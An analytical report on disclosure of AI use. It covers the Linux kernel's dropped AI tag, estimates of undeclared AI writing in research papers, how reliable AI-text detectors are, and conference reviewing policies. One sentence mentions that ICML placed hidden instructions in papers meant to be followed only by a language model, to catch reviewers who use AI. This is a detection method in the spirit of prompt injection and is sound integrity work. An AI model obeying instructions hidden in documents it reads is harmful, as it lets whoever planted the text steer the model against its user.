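Levin's main evidence was a count of commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate. Excluding merges, 1,884 of 18,533 commits, or about 10 per cent, carried the tag. Developers believe actual AI use is much wider. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed at the Summit that roughly 90 per cent of contributors now use language models.

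Airlie was guessing about people and the count is of patches, so the two figures do not show that 80 per cent of patches broke the rule. Someone who uses AI every day may write most patches without it, or use it only in ways that Burkov would not have tagged. The count also misses patches from contributors who complied but whose maintainer removed the tag. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* had predicted in September that any count would be too low, partly because the guidelines exempt trivial uses of tools.

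How badly the rule was failing depends on the share of patches that should have carried the tag, which nobody has measured. The table shows the result for three hypothetical shares, assuming that every tag was truthful.

| Share of commits that needed the tag | Share of those that carried it | Share of untagged commits that should have had it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
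| 90% | 11% | 89% |

Under the first assumption, compliance was poor, but a missing tag was still informative. Under the other two, maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. A tag that was present was informative under all three, as Stoakes argued in July. The figure is therefore good evidence that maintainers could not use the tag to sort patches into AI-assisted and human-written, but weaker evidence that the tag was useless.

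The figure is not evidence that enforcement would have failed either, because few maintainers had tried it. Compliance may even have been improving, as the share of tagged commits was about twice what Corbet had found in 7.2. But his count covered only the first release candidate, and AI use was probably rising. The tags would also have been a poor basis for the bug-rate comparison Stoakes hoped for. If careful developers were more likely to declare AI use, tagged patches would have fewer bugs than AI-assisted patches as a whole.

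### Pinchart's objection and Torvalds's reply

In the discussion of Levin's patch, Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them, and he wanted another disclosure mechanism to replace the tag. Stoakes had made a similar point in July, observing that every kernel rule has people who break it.

Torvalds replied on 13 October that Pinchart should stop using compilers, write his patches in assembly code, the low-level language that compilers produce, and give up his text editor for commit messages. He called "don't use AI for X" an idiotic concept and said that the project would not make "stupid rules" against particular tools. He expected developers to do their best and understand what they submit.

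The comparison with compilers is a stronger argument against banning AI than against asking for disclosure. Torvalds himself had written in November 2025 that people should describe tool-assisted patches and explain how they had used the tool. A compiler also translates a design that the developer has already written down, whereas a language model may choose the design, and then the reviewer needs to know whether anybody has examined that choice.

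Critics outside the project raised a different objection, about the permanent record. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, argued that without the tag it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. The post also quoted US Copyright Office guidance that people may claim copyright in their own contributions to a work that includes AI-generated material. LPAR concluded that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel came from AI, the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in the United States.

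Without the tag, a developer who finds a bug in a commit will have to look up the original message in the mailing list archive to see whether the submitter declared AI use. But the tag was never much of a copyright record, because it named a tool without marking which lines the tool wrote, and 90 per cent of commits did not have one. Under the passage that LPAR quoted, people can also claim the parts they wrote themselves, and the kernel contains decades of human-written code. The claim that the kernel's licence would become unenforceable goes well beyond that guidance.

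### What remains, and whether the change is in force

The human submitter must still sign off each patch under the Developer Certificate of Origin and take responsibility for all of it. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches, and the Summit suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter. Ryabitsev proposed something similar in July 2025, along with a standard footer for cover letters that people could search for in the list archives. If contributors used it, developers could recover much of what the tag recorded from the archives, but not from the source code alone.

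The separate guide to tool-generated content also stays. A reply to Layton's July patch pointed out that it still clearly asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools, with or without the tag. According to The Next Web, maintainers may treat a tool-assisted series like any other, demand extra testing, give it lower priority, or reject it without detailed review. That is much of the freedom Babka had asked for. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstated the change, since the project decided to drop one form of declaration but kept the general request for disclosure.

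Maintainers are also adding checks that don't depend on what contributors declare. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that Kicinski announced in August that funding was in place to review patches with Meta's models. Several models examine each patch to try to weed out problems that the models invent.

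On 15 October Posch considered the tag's removal certain. A day later Linuxiac reported that several prominent maintainers supported Levin's patch but nobody had merged it. On 26 October Antipov (2026), in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* ("Linux will stop asking whether AI wrote the code"), still described the change as yet to happen. It is unclear whether maintainers have merged the patch since then.

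## How much AI use is declared, and why so little

About 10 per cent of the commits in Linux 7.3 carried the kernel's AI tag, but nobody has measured how many should have. AI use is easier to estimate in scientific papers, because researchers can compare new papers with millions from before ChatGPT. Their estimates for whole fields are far higher than what authors declare.

### Estimating AI use across thousands of texts

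Language models overuse certain words that fit almost any topic, such as "potential" and "delves". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) tracked AI-assisted writing by the sudden rise of such words, and concluded that vocabulary had changed more than it did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this idea into an estimate of how many papers had AI help. They worked with 379 marker words and 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain a marker word if nobody used AI, *r* the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and *b* the share of papers with AI help. The share of all papers that contain the word, *q*, is then a mixture:

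*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *br*, and therefore *b* = (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

To estimate *p*, they fitted a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to later years. They could not observe *r*, but it is a share and cannot exceed 1, so *b* must be at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, where the line had predicted 33 per cent. At least about 25 per cent of the abstracts (0.17/0.67) therefore had AI help.

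Counting papers that contain a single word gives a low minimum, so they also counted papers containing at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains such a word, which brings *r* close to 1 and the minimum close to *b*. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true value. For full papers, it gave a minimum of 52 per cent in 2024, 77 per cent in 2025 and 89 per cent in December 2025.

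The same words are almost useless for judging one text. If 68 per cent of the December abstracts had AI help, as Holzwarth and colleagues estimate, *r* for "these" is about 58 per cent by the equation. An abstract that contains the word then has a 79 per cent chance of being AI-assisted, compared with 68 per cent for an abstract picked at random, so an editor who accused authors on that basis would be wrong about one in five of them. Across 10,000 abstracts, however, chance would typically change the word's frequency by about half a percentage point, and the observed gap was 17 points.

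Detectors work in bulk for a similar reason, if their error rates are known. unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, ran it on the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers, with the threshold set to flag 0.4 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. According to unslop, the detector catches 85 per cent of AI-written academic text at that setting. It flagged about a third of new papers. Correcting for both kinds of error gives (0.33 − 0.004) / (0.85 − 0.004), or about 39 per cent. The correction fails if real papers are harder to detect than the test texts, as lightly edited ones probably are.

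Averaging removes errors that vary from text to text, but not those that affect every text in the same direction. For word counts, the most likely source of such an error is *p*, the frequency the marker words would have had without language models. The astronomy blogger and journal editor telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, quotes a paper that found AI assistance in more than half of recent astronomy papers and declarations in only a tiny fraction of them. The paper acknowledges that this frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022". If people have picked up "these" from reading chatbots, and 38 per cent of human-written abstracts would now contain it, the minimum estimate for December 2025 would fall from 25 to 19 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such drift to be small, and some authors now avoid the marker words, which biases the estimate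 in the opposite direction.

The main alternative is to measure *r* by having language models write sample texts. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI use at the level of whole collections for 1,121,912 preprints and published papers. Such estimates depend on which models and prompts produce the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, of which one estimated 35 per cent and the other 18.

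Judgments about whether AI wrote a single text may be getting more reliable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) argues that the newest language models can tell human writing from AI writing without a large sample. Nearly all estimates of undeclared use rely on older methods.

### Whether journal policies changed anything

He and Bu, who had found AI policies at about 70 per cent of 5,114 leading journals, also tested whether the policies affected how much authors used AI. They applied Liang's method to the abstracts of 5,235,012 papers that those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. The method estimates how much of a group of abstracts is machine-written by finding the mixture of human and machine writing that best explains how often each adjective appears. Estimated AI content rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.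 This was also true within each discipline, for authors from English-speaking and other countries, and in journals with more or less open access.

He and Bu repeated the analysis with a list of 110 words typical of AI writing and with the excess-word method. Both gave nearly the same trend as the original method, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. A commercial detector, ZeroGPT, agreed less closely (0.66) on a sample of 30 abstracts a month. The close agreement is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest, because the original method and the two alternatives all count words and would share any error in the baseline.

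He and Bu looked for declarations of AI use in 75,172 full papers published since 2023. They used a program to find passages that mentioned AI tools and a language model to classify whether each passage declared help with the writing. Only 76 papers, about 0.1 per cent, declared such help in the methods or acknowledgements. The rate grew from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that in that quarter about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

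That ratio could be too low or too high. It implies that about 17 per cent of papers used AI. If the 2024 estimate of 52 per cent for biomedical papers held across all fields, the ratio would be above 120 to one. But He and Bu may have missed some declarations. They counted only those in the methods and acknowledgements, although they found that many journals want the statement in a section just before the references. They also excluded AI use for anything other than writing.

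He and Bu's comparison supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the policies had largely failed to restrain AI use. Nearly all the policies permit AI, and 96.8 per cent of the journals that allow it accept it for writing and editing. A rule that allows AI use if it is disclosed gives authors no reason to use it less, so parallel growth would be expected even if everybody obeyed. The 27 journals that prohibited AI were too few to analyse separately. He and Bu acknowledge in their discussion that preventing AI use may not be the point of such policies.

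Another weakness is that the comparison is based on which journals had a policy in January 2025, not on when each adopted it. A 2023 paper in the "policy" group may have appeared before its journal had any rule, and papers often take months to be published after submission. Mixing papers from before and after a rule makes the groups more alike and could hide a modest effect. Many authors also submit to journals in both groups, sending a paper to the second when the first rejects it, and they are unlikely to write differently for each. The comparison still makes it unlikely that having a policy sharply reduced AI writing.

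Two-thirds of the 76 declarations were in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 per cent of the journals had one, so policies do not seem to have made declarations more common. The comparison is rough, because 76 is a small number and journals publish very different numbers of papers. He and Bu see the rising rate of declaration as a sign that policies are guiding some authors towards openness, but growing AI use alone could also have raised it. Not every policy requires a declaration. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) notes that its publisher, IOP Publishing, only "encourages" authors to be transparent.

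### Why declaration rates differ

Other counts give much higher rates. In 2024, authors declared AI use on the submission forms of 5.7 per cent of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 BMJ journals. In September 2025 Science reported publisher data showing that about four times as many authors had used AI as had admitted it, a gap a tenth the size of He and Bu's. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, by Abrishami for the research group Epoch AI, found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged a language model. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted statements about AI use at two computer science conferences, ICLR and the language-processing conference EMNLP.

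| Count | Texts | What counted as a declaration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal papers, early 2025 | Statement about help with writing, in the published paper | 0.43% |
| BMJ journals | Submitted manuscripts, 2024 | Answer on the submission form | 5.7% |
| Abrishami | Biology preprints | Acknowledgement of language-model use | 17% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Disclosure statement | 40% |
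| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Disclosure statement | 64% |

Part of the difference comes from how authors are asked. With a form, everyone who submits is asked, and saying nothing counts as an answer, whereas a published statement appears only if the author remembers the rule and finds the right place for it. An answer on a form may also never appear in the published article. Authors at the BMJ journals still declared little AI use compared with their likely use. If the 52 per cent estimate for biomedical papers in 2024 applied to them, about nine had used AI for each one who declared it.

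The threshold for disclosure matters at least as much. ICLR's 2026 rule covered any use of a language model, including editing, and carried a penalty. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that the computational linguistics society that runs EMNLP requires disclosure only under certain conditions, which leaves more authors with nothing to declare. Computer scientists also tend to be more open about AI than other researchers. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much ICLR's stricter rule achieved by itself.

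A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee useful statements. Researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey consistently expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98 per cent of the statements at EMNLP and 77 per cent at ICLR did not mention responsibility. Authors most often declared using AI to polish text and edit code, which the survey's respondents cared less about.

A low declaration rate does not measure rule-breaking, because word counts also pick up language editing, which Springer Nature and several other publishers exempt from disclosure. Holzwarth and colleagues found AI use in 68 per cent of 255-word passages from Discussion sections and 32 per cent of those from Methods sections. This shows where authors use AI most, but edited and generated sentences can contain the same marker words. An unknown share of undeclared use is therefore allowed under publishers'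 rules.

In software, declared AI use is harder to compare with actual use, because code leaves too little choice of wording for the word-frequency method to work. Counting commit trailers on GitHub would not give a compliance rate either, because some coding agents add them by default and some projects forbid them.

### What researchers say about their silence

He and Bu suggested that authors might be unaware of the rules, unsure how much AI use they have to declare, or worried about how editors and reviewers would react. Times Higher Education used the last suggestion in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), but He and Bu did not ask any authors. Surveys give more direct evidence. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers, whose reasons for not disclosing included that they judged their use appropriate and felt AI had become normal.

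Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits researchers' manuscripts, has trained more than 30,000 researchers in responsible AI use and often asks them why they don't report it. In The Scholarly Kitchen in January 2026, he listed fear first, because a paper has to pass several gatekeepers and one who dislikes AI is enough to block it. He wrote that researchers also trust their own judgement about AI but not other people's. He added that some confuse AI use with plagiarism and try to hide it, and that his company has seen a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts.

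Staiman also lists reasons other than fear. Publishers want different details in different places, and writing a proper statement can take hours. AI is now built into word processors and search engines, so some authors hardly notice they are using it. One early-career researcher told him that he declares AI only for tasks he could not have done himself. Some authors know that publishers rarely check. Staiman's evidence is informal and comes from people who attended his courses, and his company earns money from the problem he describes, but his account covers most of the explanations found in surveys.

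Authors who don't declare AI use out of fear know that they should, whereas those who regard a chatbot as a better spell-checker think there is nothing to declare. The second group may be large. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 72 per cent for papers from countries where English is not the main native language and 37 per cent for the rest, and in South Korea it was three times as common as in Britain. These differences are consistent with authors using AI for translation and correction, but don't prove it. Authors who use AI this way also have reason to fear declaring it, since a declaration may draw attention to their English. Experiments on whether readers mark down work that declares AI use have had mixed results.

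Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, was less forgiving. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, he rejected He and Bu's description of staying silent as a "cautious approach", telling Bradford, "I would describe it as a lie". He compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. But he also blamed publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. That criticism is hard to reconcile with calling every silent author a liar, because someone who misjudges an unclear boundary is hardly lying.

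The conference figures suggest that a clear rule can get authors to disclose AI uses they don't think need disclosure. Computer scientists told Mohapatra and Pruthi that polishing text rarely needs to be disclosed, yet it was among the uses authors declared most often at ICLR and EMNLP. If authors failed to disclose mainly because they were convinced that editing doesn't count, it should have been among the uses they declared least.

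### The rise of disclosure in mathematics

The share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In 6 per cent, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine.

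For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new mathematics preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of these, 53 included a statement that AI was used for the mathematics, eight that it was used only for language, typesetting or figures, and six that it was not used. The other 85 had no statement.

Compulsory rules cannot explain much of the rise, because most of it came before them. Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements in new submissions by the end of the year. In late October, *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) was still urging mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed statements. A professional norm is a more likely explanation. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* called for disclosure in June, and the share of papers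 acknowledging AI use rose sixfold between April and August.

A run of AI proofs in the same months also made the tools far more attractive to mathematicians. More use produces more declarations even if each user is no more willing to declare it, so the timing doesn't show whether declarations rose because the norm changed or because more people used AI. The share of papers that disclose AI use is also hard to interpret without knowing how many used it. If half of all papers disclose it, the declaration rate among users is 83 per cent if 60 per cent of papers used AI, but only 56 per cent if 90 per cent did.

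Of the explanations for why so few authors declare AI use, stigma fits the evidence from mathematics least well. The mathematicians in De Bie's study were far more likely to declare help with the mathematics than with the language, although admitting that AI contributed to a proof would seem more damaging than admitting that it corrected the prose. One possible reason is that readers can check a proof line by line, whoever found it, but have to trust that the researchers in a clinical study did what they describe, so mathematicians may lose less by being open. Their choice also fits the view that only substantive use needs declaring, which suggests that some authors in other fields don't declare AI use because they used it only for editing.

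Some authors leave out a disclosure statement by oversight. De Bie emailed every paper's authors in his sample, thanked those who had included a statement and asked the others to add one, even if they had not used AI. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results, and several authors promised to include a statement in their first revision. Others refused to name the model they had used. Of the 91 papers that did not declare any AI use, only six included a statement ruling it out, so a reader could not tell whether the other 85 were written without AI or by people who had not mentioned it. De Bie's request for statements of non-use addresses this ambiguity, which would remain even if more authors declared AI use.

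## Identifying AI use in a single paper, review or patch

Word counts show that most biomedical papers from late 2025 had AI help, but an editor can't use them to determine whether a particular paper did. Conferences have tried two ways of checking thousands of individual texts at once. Several have run detectors, which judge a text by its wording, and ICML added hidden text to papers with instructions that only a language model was likely to follow. Open-source maintainers have fewer options because detectors perform badly on code.

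### How detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates from wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the usual summary is

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*)

Some detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns its words higher probabilities. If the model gave every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Other detectors are classifiers, which learn the difference from labelled examples. Two commercial classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, were trained on very large collections of human texts and AI imitations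 of them.

By default, Pangram splits a long paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window with an AI probability above 0.75, as NeurIPS explained when it used the product in 2026. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper can score 100 per cent even if AI didn't write every sentence.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector returns only a label and a score, so nobody can check its verdict against evidence. An accused author therefore has nothing specific to answer, whereas a plagiarism checker can show an editor the copied passage.

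### Error rates in independent tests

Detectors can flag human work as AI-made (a false positive) or pass AI-made work as human (a miss). Vendors advertise very low rates of both errors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected their claims, which include 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram, and 99.76 per cent accuracy with 0.08 per cent false positives for GPTZero.

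Independent tests largely support the claims about false positives. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither product flagged any of 200 human-written texts. In a larger test, reported in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018.

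Free detectors vary far more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four perplexity-style detectors flagged nearly every manuscript, the classifier RADAR flagged 88 per cent, and Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none. Park and colleagues used each detector as supplied, so some of the worst results probably reflect badly chosen thresholds. A low false-positive rate doesn't make a detector reliable, since Binoculars missed more than two-thirds of the AI-rewritten abstracts from every model that Nakajima and Mizuno tried.

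The main weakness of commercial detectors is that they miss AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite PNAS abstracts, then tested Pangram on 400 rewrites from each model. Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of those from GPT-5 and 79.8 per cent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released in 2026. It missed 45 per cent of rewrites in the health sciences and 27 per cent in the social sciences.

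Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1 per cent of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85 per cent of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new models. But they caught just 27 per cent of GPT-5's and 4 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models also caught almost nothing that GPT-4 had written.

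Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model, and the detectors wrongly flagged 12 per cent of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged under 1 per cent but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the models tested, and a single new release can make it obsolete. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

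A whole paper gives a detector more text to work with than an abstract does. Detectors also do better on text that a model writes from scratch. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that Pangram caught 98.3 per cent of fully AI-generated peer reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8 per cent.

### Edited text and non-native writers

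Many rules permit AI for polishing and forbid it for writing, and detectors are worst at telling these apart. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews that people had written in 2017 or earlier and used language models to improve the grammar and flow without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews as AI-written and GPTZero 3.4 per cent, although both detectors also had a "mixed" label available. For the unpolished originals, the rates were zero and 1 per cent. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that these last two rates may understate the detectors' usual error, because the original reviews are public and the companies may have trained their products on them.

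When reviewers uploaded the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve their content, the model tended to add new points, and detectors flagged the resulting reviews more often. A reviewer who only wanted better English could break the rule without noticing.

Treating "mixed" labels as evidence of AI use makes false positives much more common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Few essays received the "AI" label, but counting mixed labels and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

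The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair dates from 2023. Detectors of the time flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which presents this experiment, attributes the errors to low perplexity, or predictable wording, which is more common among people with a smaller vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT improved their vocabulary.

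Later work suggests that this result depended on the detectors, the length of the texts and the language. The plagiarism-detection company Turnitin reported a gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum it recommends. In Czech, non-native speakers' essays were less predictable on average than native speakers', the reverse of the English pattern (*Different Time, Different Language*, 2026). Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after correction by professional editors who were all native speakers. After correction, the detector MAGE flagged 8 per cent of the manuscripts instead of 17, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 32 per cent instead of 25. One of the three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

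Non-native writers may now be more likely to be wrongly flagged for using permitted AI help than for their own English. Saha and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged reviews that people had written and AI had translated. Authors in countries where English isn't the main language use AI about twice as much as others, so they would receive more of these flags even if a detector treated everyone's unaided writing equally.

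### Code

A detector has less evidence to work with in a patch than in a paper, because code leaves little choice of wording. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven prose detectors on code, and they performed poorly.

Detectors built for code do well mainly on code like their training examples. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than a million samples from 43 models and found that existing detectors failed on unfamiliar programming languages and types of software. Its own detectors improved when trained on deliberately disguised samples, but this requires knowing what the disguise looks like. *AICD Bench* (2026) is a harder test, with two million samples, nine languages and 77 models. On code unlike the training examples, the best detector, a simple statistical classifier, did worse than random guessing, so the cues it had learned must have favoured the wrong answer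 there.

Detectors did especially badly on code that a person and a model had written together, which is what many AI-assisted patches contain. Researchers can use these tools to study trends, but *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes its own detector results as only a proxy. A maintainer could run a prose detector on the pull request description, but many descriptions fall below Turnitin's 300-word minimum, and a project may permit AI in descriptions. That leaves maintainers with Kroah-Hartman's method of asking the contributor.

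### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about a large share of the texts it flags. The reason is the base rate, the share of texts that really are AI-written. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI texts that it catches) and *f* its false-positive rate. The chance that a flag is right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human texts, so about 96 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 20 are AI-written, the same detector flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human texts, so only about 65 per cent of its flags are correct.

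The table compares this detector with a more cautious one, which has roughly the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on Muse-Glimmer.

| Share of texts that are AI-written | Chance that a flag is right: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | Chance that a flag is right: catches 20%, wrongly flags 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 15% | 67% |

The cautious detector is clearly better for accusing individuals, though it misses four in five AI texts. But its false-positive rate is estimated from a single error in 5,000 abstracts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.11 per cent. At that rate, the share of flagged texts that are AI-written would fall from the 95 per cent in the table to 79 per cent.

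The calculation also assumes that every human author is equally likely to be falsely flagged. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, object that someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will be falsely flagged repeatedly, however low the average rate. The average rate therefore cannot settle a dispute about one person's text. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, made a related criticism of treating overall accuracy as a verdict on a particular text, after a journalist alleged that a prize-winning short story was AI-written.

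Even a low error rate produces many wrong flags at a large conference. If people had written all 76,139 reviews at ICLR 2026 without AI, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 761. If reviewers had used AI to polish half of the reviews, Pangram's 3.1 per cent error rate on polished text would have produced about 1,180 wrong flags from that half alone.

### Detectors at ICLR and NeurIPS

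ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on every review and emailed area chairs only about reviews that both labelled as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review, like unusual shortness. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality would lose their place in the reviewing pool. The organisers also gave area chairs a list of papers with a high proportion of AI text. The organisers had announced during the review period that they would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or fabricated references.

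This caution was sensible because ICLR let reviewers use AI if they declared it, so even a perfect detector would not have shown that a reviewer had broken a rule. The organisers also didn't want to penalise reviewers who had used AI for the wording but had made reasonable judgements.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives, but by an unknown amount. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written reviews and their errors are unrelated, both would flag about 8 of 76,139 such reviews. If they make mistakes on the same texts, the number could approach 761. Requiring agreement also misses some AI-generated text that a single detector would catch. When *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 of them human.

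Pangram, an outside company, made a much bolder claim about the same conference. Graham Neubig, a researcher who had submitted a paper, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that Pangram then analysed 75,800 reviews and judged 21 per cent to be fully AI-generated, with signs of AI use in more than half. As a control, the company tested more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 and judged none to be fully AI-generated and 12 to be lightly edited by AI.

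Saha and colleagues think that 21 per cent is probably too high because it includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. Polishing alone probably explains little of the figure. Even if reviewers had polished every review with AI, a 3.1 per cent error rate would have produced about 2,350 flags, but Pangram reported nearly 16,000. Reviewers who read the paper, note the main points and have a model expand them are a more important source of doubt, because the wording of their reviews is mostly AI's but the judgement may be their own. The 2022 control contained no such reviews, so it doesn't settle this. It may also make Pangram look more accurate than it is, since ICLR's old reviews are public and could have been in the training data.

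NeurIPS went further in 2026 in its track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The track required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, so a detector's result bore directly on the rule. Its chairs used Pangram with windows of about 100 words and combined the scores with other evidence. They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 per cent:

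- 77 for a score of at least 0.9;
- 79 for a score of at least 0.8, where an author had also submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected;
- 22 for a score of at least 0.5, where the authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

Another 123 submissions scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and their authors had to show that they had complied or have the paper rejected. The chairs wanted a version history with a draft from before the use of AI and an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. Only authors who had kept a provenance record could easily supply this evidence. Declaring AI use also mattered in the last group of rejections, since a score of 0.5 did not lead to rejection if the authors had admitted using AI.

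The chairs tested Pangram before relying on it. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 scored 0.5 or more, and Pangram flagged none of ten passages edited with AI in permitted ways. But if the true error rate were the 3.1 per cent that Saha and colleagues found, a test of ten passages would show no errors about 73 per cent of the time. Saha and colleagues still think the decisions may have been sound, because a detector is unlikely to be wrong about most windows of a long paper. That assumes errors in different windows are unrelated, but an author's style runs through the whole paper and could cause the same error in many windows.

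Without a detector, an editor's only evidence of AI use may be a reviewer's impression. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes reviewing three papers in two months that he was sure AI had largely written. All three journals required disclosure, but the statements were missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who declined to act, some saying that they couldn't.

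### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML 2025 had banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 the organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them split. About 40 per cent strongly preferred a ban, about 30 per cent strongly preferred to use the tools, and about 40 per cent said that they would struggle without AI for writing or might stop reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, therefore offered two policies:

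- Policy A banned language models from every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers.
- Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish the review. Reviewers could not ask a model to assess the paper, summarise it, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

The organisers knew that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools for reviewers under Policy B. They also admitted that they couldn't realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use only AI services that don't train on the papers.

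Of 16,824 ICML reviewers, 2,726 preferred a ban on using LLMs in reviewing, 5,711 preferred limited use and 8,387 accepted either (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). For 29 per cent of main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban, which committed them to following it in their own reviewing. ICML did not apply the ban to anyone who preferred limited use.

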